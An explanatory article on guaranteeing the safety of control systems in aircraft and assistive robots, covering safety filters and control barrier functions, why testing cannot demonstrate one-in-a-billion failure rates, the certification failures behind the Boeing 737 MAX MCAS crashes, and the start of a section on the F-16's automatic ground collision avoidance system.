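# Guaranteeing the Safety of Control Systems in Aircraft and Assistive Robots

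## Why these machines need safety guarantees, and what a guarantee is

Safety-critical control is the branch of control engineering that puts keeping a machine out of dangerous states ahead of performance. A controller is the software or circuitry that, many times a second, turns sensor readings and a person's commands into instructions for motors, brakes or control surfaces. An occasional bad instruction wastes time or money in most machines, but it can injure or kill in an airliner or in a robot that helps a disabled person walk or eat. Engineers who build such machines therefore look for a safety guarantee, which is an argument that the machine will stay out of certain dangerous states as long as stated conditions hold.

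Research on safety guarantees often uses aircraft and assistive robots as motivating examples. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024), a review of the field, lists failures that must never happen, including a robotic prosthesis forcing its user's joint past its range of motion and a drone falling out of the sky.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

The harm in these cases is severe and irreversible. Flying is now very safe. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. With nearly 40 million flights a year, that is still about seven fatal accidents annually, and a single one can kill everyone on board. An assistive robot endangers fewer people, but it works in contact with a body that is often frail, and someone wearing a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame for the legs) cannot step away from it.

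A factory robot that goes wrong can be made safe by cutting its power. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that ground vehicles and vertical-take-off aircraft can bring themselves to rest somewhere safe. A fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up, so its nearest equivalent to resting is circling in clear air. A walking exoskeleton has a similar problem. Halfway through a step, the wearer is balancing on one leg, and if the motors go slack, machine and wearer fall together. Because neither machine can safely be switched off mid-flight or mid-step, its controller has to keep working at least well enough to reach a runway or a stable stance.

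The designer also cannot count on the person to step in. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 fighter in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. An automatic system pulled the aircraft out of the dive that followed. Someone with paralysed legs cannot stop a stumbling exoskeleton from falling, and a wheelchair user with slow reactions may not let go of the joystick in time.

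### Four kinds of uncertainty

Safety is hard to guarantee because engineers can't predict exactly how a machine will move. They face four kinds of uncertainty: the machine's own dynamics, its surroundings, its sensors, and the people in and around it.

Even a machine that its makers know well changes during use. An aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. Its drag coefficient hardly changes, but engineers know it only as precisely as a wind tunnel can measure it. *Applied Safety Critical Control* (Gurriet, 2020), a Caltech thesis whose applications include a lower-body exoskeleton, uses mass and drag coefficient as examples of quantities to which a designer should assign a range of values instead of a single one. Motors wear out, and they do not deliver exactly the force that the controller commands. Commands also take effect late, because a digital controller has to read its sensors, compute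 and transmit before anything moves.

The surroundings include wind, slippery floors, furniture and other traffic. Gurriet uses the example of wind, which varies and is hard to predict. Next month's wind can't be measured in advance, so the range has to be set by deciding the conditions in which the aircraft may fly. Those declared conditions are the machine's operational domain, and evidence about its safety holds only within them.

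Sensors matter because a controller acts on estimates of the machine's position and speed, never on the true values. Readings are noisy, and one object can hide another. A designer can have the controller track every state consistent with the readings, or how probable each state is, but either way the controller has to act safely without knowing which state the machine and its surroundings are actually in.

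Human behaviour is the hardest thing to put limits on. What a confused pilot will do with the stick, for example, has no physical limit comparable to the limit on a brake's force. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a paper on robot control, lists unpredictable human behaviour among the things a robot near people must respond to quickly. In aircraft and assistive robots, a person can be the source of the commands, the load the machine carries, or a bystander in its path. An exoskeleton wearer is both the source of the commands and the load.

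### Safe sets, invariance and the safety filter

A machine's state is a list of numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, that is enough to predict its motion. The safe set is the collection of states that meet a stated safety requirement, which has to cover the future as well as the present. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour: it has not hit anything, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. They call all the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet the constraint set, and reserve "safe set" for a part of it within which the controller can keep the machine indefinitely.

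The phrase "for good" refers to a property called forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it always stays inside it. This depends on both the machine and its controller, so changing the controller or weakening the brakes can shrink the safe set or eliminate it.

To check invariance, engineers describe the safe set with a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo showed that, under mild technical conditions, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary, where h = 0. Intuitively, a state can leave the set only by crossing its boundary. But designers also want a rule for the inside of the set, which Nagumo's condition doesn't cover. One early rule required that h never decrease anywhere. This works but is far too strict, because the machine could never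 move closer to a limit, however far away it was.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the version now in common use. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state some available command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, for instance a positive constant times h. Far inside the safe set h is large, and the condition lets it fall quickly. Near the edge h may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. Ames and colleagues state the theorem that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. It also draws the system back if noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. That helps an aircraft that has strayed past a speed limit. It does nothing for one that has hit the ground.

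A safety filter puts the condition to work. The filter sits between whoever gives the commands (a pilot, a wheelchair user, a learned controller) and the motors. At each control step it takes the requested command u_req and solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ½‖u − u_req‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

It finds, among the commands that meet the safety condition, the one closest to the request. If the request is already safe, it goes through unchanged and the person notices nothing. Many machines have equations of motion that are linear in the command. For these machines the constraint is linear too, so the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough to repeat at every step. With a single constraint and no limits on the motors, the solution has an explicit formula. Real motors have limits, and the designer has to build them into h.

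*Beyond Terminal Constraints* notes that learned controllers often lack formal guarantees, and a human pilot has none either. Much of the filter's appeal is that, if the filter is sound, the safety argument does not depend on who or what issues the commands. Hobbs and colleagues add that the argument need not be repeated when engineers update the main controller, but they warn that engineers still need some confidence in that controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on a filter of this type that flew on an F-16 test jet. Other designs do not adjust the command but switch to a backup controller that performs a simple, trusted manoeuvre.

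### A braking example

Take a vehicle that rolls at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, straight towards a wall. Its brakes can slow it by 1 m/s². A vehicle at speed v with braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, here 2.25/2 = 1.125 m. With d for the distance to the wall, a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/(2b),

the room left over after a full stop. Hobbs and colleagues work the same example for b = 1, with an h that is twice this one and therefore describes the same safe set.

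Suppose the designer picks α(h) = h, in units of metres and seconds. If u is the acceleration (negative for braking), the rate of change of h is −v − vu/b, and the safety condition becomes u ≤ b(h/v − 1). At 3 m from the wall, h is 1.875 m, so the filter allows an acceleration of up to 0.25 m/s². At 2 m, it requires braking of at least 0.42 m/s², whatever the joystick command. At 1.125 m, h is zero and the filter requires the full 1 m/s² of braking. It never requires more than that, because h already accounts for the braking limit. The rule that h must never decrease would instead force the vehicle to brake at full strength at any distance from the wall.

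All of this is correct if the vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² with no delay. If the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, the vehicle covers another 0.3 m and needs 1.425 m to stop. If the floor is also wet and the brakes manage only 0.7 m/s², the braking itself takes 1.61 m and the total is about 1.9 m. The table shows what happens if the filter, still designed for perfect brakes, lets the vehicle roll on at 1.5 m/s and orders full braking at the last moment, 1.125 m from the wall.

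| Actual braking | Actual delay | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | none | 1.125 m | 0 |
| 1 m/s² | 0.2 s | 1.425 m | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.7 m/s² | none | 1.61 m | 0.82 m/s |
| 0.7 m/s² | 0.2 s | 1.91 m | 1.05 m/s |

In the last row, the vehicle hits the wall with about half its initial energy, even though the filter's proof is correct. Gurriet tested the same two weak points on a real two-wheeled vehicle, changing its mass in some runs and the frequency of its control loop in others to see when the vehicle stayed safe.

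The obvious fix is to assume 0.7 m/s² and 0.2 s from the start. The guarantee then covers the wet floor, but the vehicle keeps some 70% more distance from everything in front of it. That extra distance is unnecessary on a dry floor and a nuisance for someone trying to pull up to a table. Gurriet explains that, in general, allowing a wider range of values in a model makes the range more likely to contain the true value but requires a more cautious controller. Hsu and colleagues note that the states in which a robot stands still without touching anything form a valid safe set, but a robot that never leaves that set is useless.

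A robust guarantee holds for every value inside a declared range. A probabilistic guarantee holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure that the designer accepts. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues for the probabilistic kind because most existing methods assume known bounds on disturbances, and such bounds are uncommon in practice. For Hsu and colleagues, the choice depends on the stakes. Rare failures may be tolerable in a robot vacuum cleaner, but where lives are at risk, the worst events are often improbable, and averages can miss them. Their argument seems stronger for a machine that carries a person, though it does not help a designer who has no trustworthy bound to declare.

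Hsu and colleagues also answer the common complaint that such guarantees set an impossible standard by promising "absolute safety". A guarantee specifies conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure, and someone still has to check whether those conditions hold.

### Why testing alone is not enough

The natural way to find out whether a machine is safe is to run it and watch. This works well for modest claims, but is difficult when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Civil aviation rules require that a failure which could destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) explains this as not expected during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Engineers usually translate this into a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

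*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that makes this extreme figure look reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of suffering the failure at least once in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much laxer target would be hard to defend.

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT = −ln(0.05), or about 3. So after T hours without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators use it too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients in a trial suffers a given side effect, the upper limit for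 its risk is 3/n. To show a failure rate below one in a billion hours, a tester would have to run one machine for about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure or a change to the design.

Testing more machines at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. If the average airline flight lasted two hours, all the world's airlines would take almost four decades to fly 3 billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA did a similar calculation for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years with ten copies on test, and still 114 years with 10,000.

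Butler and Finelli used published data from six programs to examine whether testers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Finding bugs gets slower because the frequent ones turn up early, leaving the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Bayesian statistics doesn't solve the problem either. By Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for a given number of hours without failure should assign only a 50% chance to another equally long stretch without failure.

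Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that simulation on faster computers can now supply enormous amounts of test time. The doubt is then whether the simulator resembles the real thing and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that others have read into their earlier paper. How much testing can establish depends on the system and the money available. For avionics, though, Bishop agrees in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that the bound testing provides is not low enough in practice.

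Records from real operation can also mislead. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows or overrides a driverless car's plan. The monitor can fail by overriding a safe plan or by allowing a dangerous one, and a log that only counts failures doesn't distinguish the two. They show that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the analyst tries to be cautious. Even with a more detailed log, when the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to judge whether it was necessary. The same problem arises in evaluating a safety filter on an aircraft or a wheelchair.

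### Proof, test and approval

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A proof can show that bugs are absent, but only in a mathematical description of the machine. For the vehicle above, a proof would establish that if the brakes always deliver at least 0.7 m/s² and respond within 0.2 s, and if the sensors report distance and speed correctly, then a filter built on those figures prevents the vehicle from hitting the wall. The proof covers every starting position in the safe set and everything the driver might do, which no number of trial runs could. It does not establish that the brakes deliver 0.7 m/s². Gurriet argues that nobody can prove anything about reality, and that only measurement, which always leaves some doubt, can check whether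 a model is valid.

Suppose engineers make 300 test stops on representative floors and the brakes reach 0.7 m/s² every time. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one stop in 100 falls short. That is useful, but it is nowhere near one in a billion. A proof combined with a test is about as strong as the test of its weakest assumption, unless there is an independent reason to trust that assumption more, such as the physics of the brake or a generous margin in its design. Mechanical engineers have long relied on such margins. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is harder with software, because a program can fail on one odd combination of inputs and work perfectly on all the neighbouring ones, whereas a beam bends more under more load.

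It also matters which part of the machine a proof describes. Azaiez and colleagues examined 181 papers that applied formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways to specify and check a system, to autonomous robots. In 130 of them, the researchers used model checking, in which a computer searches through the possible states of a simplified model. To describe the robot, 117 papers used discrete states with transitions between them, and only 12 used differential equations, the usual way to describe physical motion. Most of these proofs seem to concern a robot's decision logic more than its physical motion.

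A regulator's approval is an institution's decision that a product meets a set of rules. Hobbs and colleagues separate verification (did we build the system right?) and validation (did we build the right system?) from certification, which determines whether a system conforms to the criteria for its class. An aviation regulator weighs proofs, tests, analyses and how carefully the manufacturer worked, and it demands more where a failure would be worse. It does not require billions of failure-free hours, a point made in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements that borrows aviation's approach. For many medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration instead decides whether the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Azaiez and colleagues warn that what formal verification delivers can fall short of what regulators expect, so even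 a sound proof may do little to help an application.

People have disagreed for decades about whether approval on this basis deserves trust. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini objected to the aviation software standard of the day. They summarized it, in what some readers called a caricature, as requiring a very low failure probability, acknowledging that nobody could demonstrate it, and accepting some other, insufficient method instead. Others have used the same arithmetic to defend the standard, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate the number, regulators are right to certify without it. Littlewood and Strigini answered in 2011 that good practice raises the chance of a sound system without guaranteeing one, and that hard evidence of how much it helps was scarce. They observed that nobody was even collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned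 out to be false.

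## Boeing 737 MAX: a certified flight control function that relied on a wrong assumption

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a short-haul airliner first approved in 1967. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017. Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a single faulty sensor led an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly. The MCAS software worked as specified. Boeing had considered the danger of a false activation and judged it acceptable, mainly because it assumed that any trained crew would deal with it in seconds.

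### How an aircraft system gets approved

Under US rules, failures with worse consequences must be less likely. Manufacturers use a safety assessment to show that their designs comply. Most follow ARP4761, a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE International. The current edition, ARP4761A, came out in December 2023. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, describes the steps that applied to the MAX.

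Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or misbehaved, and grade the result by severity. In the preliminary system safety assessment, they propose an arrangement of sensors, computers and motors and check on paper whether it can meet the targets that follow from the grade. Once the design exists, they check the actual design in a system safety assessment. For the more severe hazards, this includes a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and a failure modes and effects analysis, which identifies the effects of each part's possible failures.

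| Severity | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Usual design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
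| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. When regulators made it, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they limited accidents from all system failures together to one in ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft might have 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit by 100, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each condition.

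The severity grade strongly affects the design. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A function that depends on this sensor alone just meets the target for a major failure but misses the catastrophic target by a factor of 10,000. If the function acts only when two independent sensors agree, both have to go wrong in the same hour. The probability of that is about one in ten billion, which meets even the catastrophic target. Designers are also not supposed to let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

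Probabilities are useful for parts that wear out or break, but they are little use for design mistakes, which are present in every copy of a system from the first day. Testing also cannot show a one-in-a-billion failure rate for software. For design mistakes, regulators rely on design assurance levels, which set how much care a manufacturer has to take. ARP4754B, also published by SAE in December 2023, covers the aircraft and its systems. It describes how to write requirements, check the assumptions behind them, trace each one to a test or analysis, and assign a level to each function and then to the software and hardware that carry it out. For the MAX, Boeing chose to meet the objectives of the previous edition, ARP4754A.

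Software has its own standard, DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA. It has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. Testers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program those tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a rule such as "act if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the measured angle is high", this takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false.

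A supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property is false. Manufacturers must still run some tests on the actual computer. Both documents start from the requirements that systems engineers hand to the programmers. If the hazard assessment was wrong, the programmers can meet every objective and still deliver a dangerous function.

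### What MCAS did and how it grew

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. The rules do not allow the pilot's controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. According to KNKT, Boeing also had a commercial reason for MCAS, which was to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

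MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally use the stabilizer for trim, setting it so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the control column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller hinged surface behind the stabilizer. If the stabilizer is far enough out of position, the elevator cannot make up for it.

MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

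MCAS was originally designed for tight turns at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour near the stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where slower air makes the tail less effective, and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The limit at high speed rose only slightly, to 0.65 degrees.

### The hazard rating

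Boeing first assessed the hazard in 2012, with pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as a false MCAS activation would, and the pilots recovered. Boeing rated the failure "major" in normal flight. KNKT explains that, because of this rating, Boeing did not have to carry out a fault tree analysis or a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for it, and could rely on a single sensor. KNKT believes an FMEA would have exposed the weakness.

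The simulation left out the sensor fault that caused the false activation. A sensor that reads much too high also sets off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column, and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that neither Boeing's simulator tests nor its written analysis covered the effect of all these warnings occurring together.

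Boeing kept the same rating after it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It reasoned that a false activation at high speed was the worst case, and that case had hardly changed. Accounts conflict on how Boeing checked the low-speed case. KNKT reports Boeing's statement that pilots tried this case in the simulator and rated it minor, but KNKT itself concludes that the stabilizer never moved the full 2.5 degrees in any simulator test.

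After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the certification. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after revision C of its software requirements. Revision D introduced the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E.

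The panel also objected to how Boeing calculated the acceptable failure rate for MCAS. Boeing classed an MCAS failure during manoeuvres outside normal flight as hazardous, so its probability had to stay below one in ten million per hour. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, the assumed share of flying that takes place outside normal flight. This allowed MCAS itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on flight testing, and the panel thought it was meant to help choose which cases to fly, not to relax a reliability target.

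The FAA was poorly placed to catch these problems. It first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing employees authorised to make findings on its behalf. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw about 1,500 people in that part of Boeing. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual, so the FAA board that decides on pilot training was not fully aware of it. The panel believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

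### Four seconds

Boeing's "major" rating depended on how the crew would respond. The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used for flight controls on all its models, in line with FAA guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and that they would carry out memorised emergency procedures.

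The assumption relied on a figure for pilot reaction time, usually one second to recognise the problem and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would travel 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

At the same rate, MCAS would have reached its original limit of 0.6 degrees after about 2.2 seconds, before the pilots were assumed to respond, so the limit itself protected against a single false activation. The 2016 change raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, which allowed the stabilizer to keep moving for more than nine seconds, and only the pilot could stop it sooner. Boeing's flight test of out-of-trim handling did not cover this movement. The test moved the stabilizer for three seconds at the slower rate of the pilots' own trim switches, a total of 0.6 degrees, while MCAS would have moved it 0.81 degrees in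 that time.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for evidence behind the three-second figure and found none. The figure goes back at least to FAA guidance on autopilots from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It began as an instruction telling test pilots, who know which failure is coming, how long to wait before correcting it. Manufacturers had come to use it to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond to a failure they did not expect. The panel cites FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. It also cites a NASA study in which working airline pilots were much slower than the guidance assumes.

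### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker ran from take-off to landing, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly once the flaps were up. KNKT estimated that the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, turning the trim wheel by hand. The captain did not record the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches in the aircraft's log. *Lion Air Flight 610*, from Cranfield University, lists this omission among the nine contributing factors that KNKT identified.

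The next morning a different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time and held his altitude. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. MCAS next ran for eight seconds and moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units on the cockpit scale. The first officer brought it back only to 3.6. As this continued, the pull on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds the rules allow for a brief two-handed effort. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

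On 7 November the FAA kept the MAX in service but ordered a change to the flight manual. Pilots were to respond to these symptoms with the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which included using the cutout switches.

On 10 March 2019, just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of that. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the FAA had advised. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. With the switches off, they could move the stabilizer only with the hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase. When members of the Joint Authorities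 Technical Review tried Boeing's engineering simulator, they found that it did not reproduce this resistance. The flight recorder shows two short electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time. All 157 people on board died.

The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, faster than Boeing had assumed, but he was responding to the force in his hands and did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had discussed repeated activations during development and decided that they were no worse than one. It assumed that the crew would fully restore the trim after each activation, which neither accident crew did consistently.

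According to KNKT, the method has a gap because engineers calculate the probability that equipment will fail but not the probability of human error, even when the pilot is the main protection. If false activations happened once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that a "major" rating allows, pilots would have to fail in fewer than one in 10,000 activations to keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion flight hours. Of the three crews whose flights the NTSB examined, one landed safely. Three flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but two crashes in three flights are hard to reconcile with a rate below one in 10,000.

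### Would a proof have helped?

If Boeing had used DO-333 to prove the MCAS software correct, the proof would have succeeded and the two aircraft would still have crashed. The requirements were for the software to move the stabilizer nose-down when the measured angle of attack was too high, to stop at the limit, and to start again five seconds after the pilot's last trim input if the reading had not dropped. The software did all of this on both accident flights.

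A proof about the whole aircraft might have been more useful. Take as the safe set all stabilizer positions at which a pilot can still hold the nose up with the column. Let x be the amount of nose-down mistrim, a the movement that MCAS adds in one activation, and r the amount the pilot then trims back. After one cycle,

x_new = x + a − r.

If r is at least as large as a in every cycle, x does not build up. If r falls short of a by any fixed amount each cycle, x grows until the aircraft leaves the safe set. The limit on each activation does not prevent this, because nothing limits the total. In the Lion Air first officer's first cycle, a was 2.0 units and r was 0.2.

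Anyone trying to prove that the aircraft stays in this safe set would quickly have found that the proof needs an assumption about r. An automatic search through the possible sequences would probably have produced the accident scenario, with one wrong reading, incomplete trimming and repeated activation. This is a reason to apply formal methods to the aircraft as a whole, which engineers seldom do.

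Its weakness is that an engineer could have repaired the proof by assuming that pilots always restore the trim in full, an assumption Boeing had already written down. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing kept such assumptions in internal coordination sheets, separate from its main requirements database, and had no obvious way to check that they stayed valid as the design changed. Mathematics could have shown how much depended on the pilots' behaviour, but to learn how pilots actually behave, Boeing would have had to test ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and all the warnings it triggers.

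Checking software against its requirements might have caught one other fault. Boeing's description of the MAX included a message, AOA DISAGREE, to warn pilots when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. The message never appeared on aircraft without an optional angle-of-attack display, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the MAX entered service. The message might have helped the crews, and also the mechanics who worked on the aircraft the night before the Lion Air crash.

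### The redesign and the new rules

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and let it return to service in November 2020. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than a set amount. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and it can never move the stabilizer so far that the pilot cannot hold the nose up with the column alone. In the notation above, the new design limits x whatever the value of r. Boeing also made the AOA DISAGREE message work on every aircraft, and pilots must train for these failures in a simulator.

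Changes to the general rules took longer and only partly address what went wrong. By 2001, an advisory group had recommended an update to the US rule on system safety, and Europe adopted those recommendations in 2003. The Joint Authorities Technical Review complained in 2019 that the delay let American manufacturers use "geriatric guidance". The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) updated the US rule and took effect on 26 September 2024. It applies the same criteria to most aircraft systems and tightens the requirements for latent failures, which go unnoticed when they happen.

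MCAS did not fail in that way, and the NTSB recommendations that the FAA cites as reasons for the rule all predate the MAX crashes. In one that is relevant to the MAX, however, the NTSB asked for guidance to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments. The FAA included such guidance in an advisory circular that accompanies the rule. In 2019, the NTSB went further and asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

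New rules normally apply to designs submitted for approval after the rules take effect. A major certification programme takes about five years, so in 2025 and 2026 the 2024 rule mostly concerns aircraft still in development. The existing MAX models keep the basis on which the FAA approved them. Congress had already addressed disclosure in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. A separate FAA rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), requires more aviation companies to run a formal programme for finding and managing hazards, as the joint panel had encouraged manufacturers to do.

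### The case for the existing process

Defenders of this process can point to its results. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credited certification with a major part in an "exemplary safety record", which in 2019 stood at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. IATA's more recent figure is lower, at one per 5.6 million flights, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of an accident. If the average flight lasts two hours, IATA's figure comes to about 0.9 fatal accidents per ten million flight hours from all causes, including weather and human error, which is slightly less than the original budget for system failures alone.

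This is good evidence that the process works for most of the aircraft now flying. It is weaker evidence about a new function on a new model, because the average accident rate across the world's fleet can stay low while one type has a serious flaw. The record also includes flights in which pilots made up for a failing system, so it doesn't show how much of the safety came from the design.

The joint panel was concerned that as systems interact in more ways, the rules will cover fewer of the ways they can go wrong, and a manufacturer may comply with every rule and still build something unsafe. It did not propose abandoning the certification process, but recommended that designers first try to remove a hazard or limit its effects, and rely on the pilot only after that. Boeing's own instructions for safe design already put the steps in that order, but the panel found that Boeing had not followed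 them for MCAS.

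## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16: a fallback that takes over from the pilot

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does not intervene in normal flight. When the aircraft is less than a second from the point where it could no longer avoid the ground, the system takes control, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The roles were reversed on the 737 MAX, where the pilots were the last protection against an automatic function that pushed the nose down. The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS across its newer F-16s in 2014. It is the clearest working example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a system in operation and a trusted fallback takes over before the system breaks a safety limit.

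### Undamaged aircraft, dead pilots

Controlled flight into terrain is an accident in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. It can happen when a fighter pilot loses track of which way is up, concentrates too long on a target, or passes out because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 such accidents involving US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

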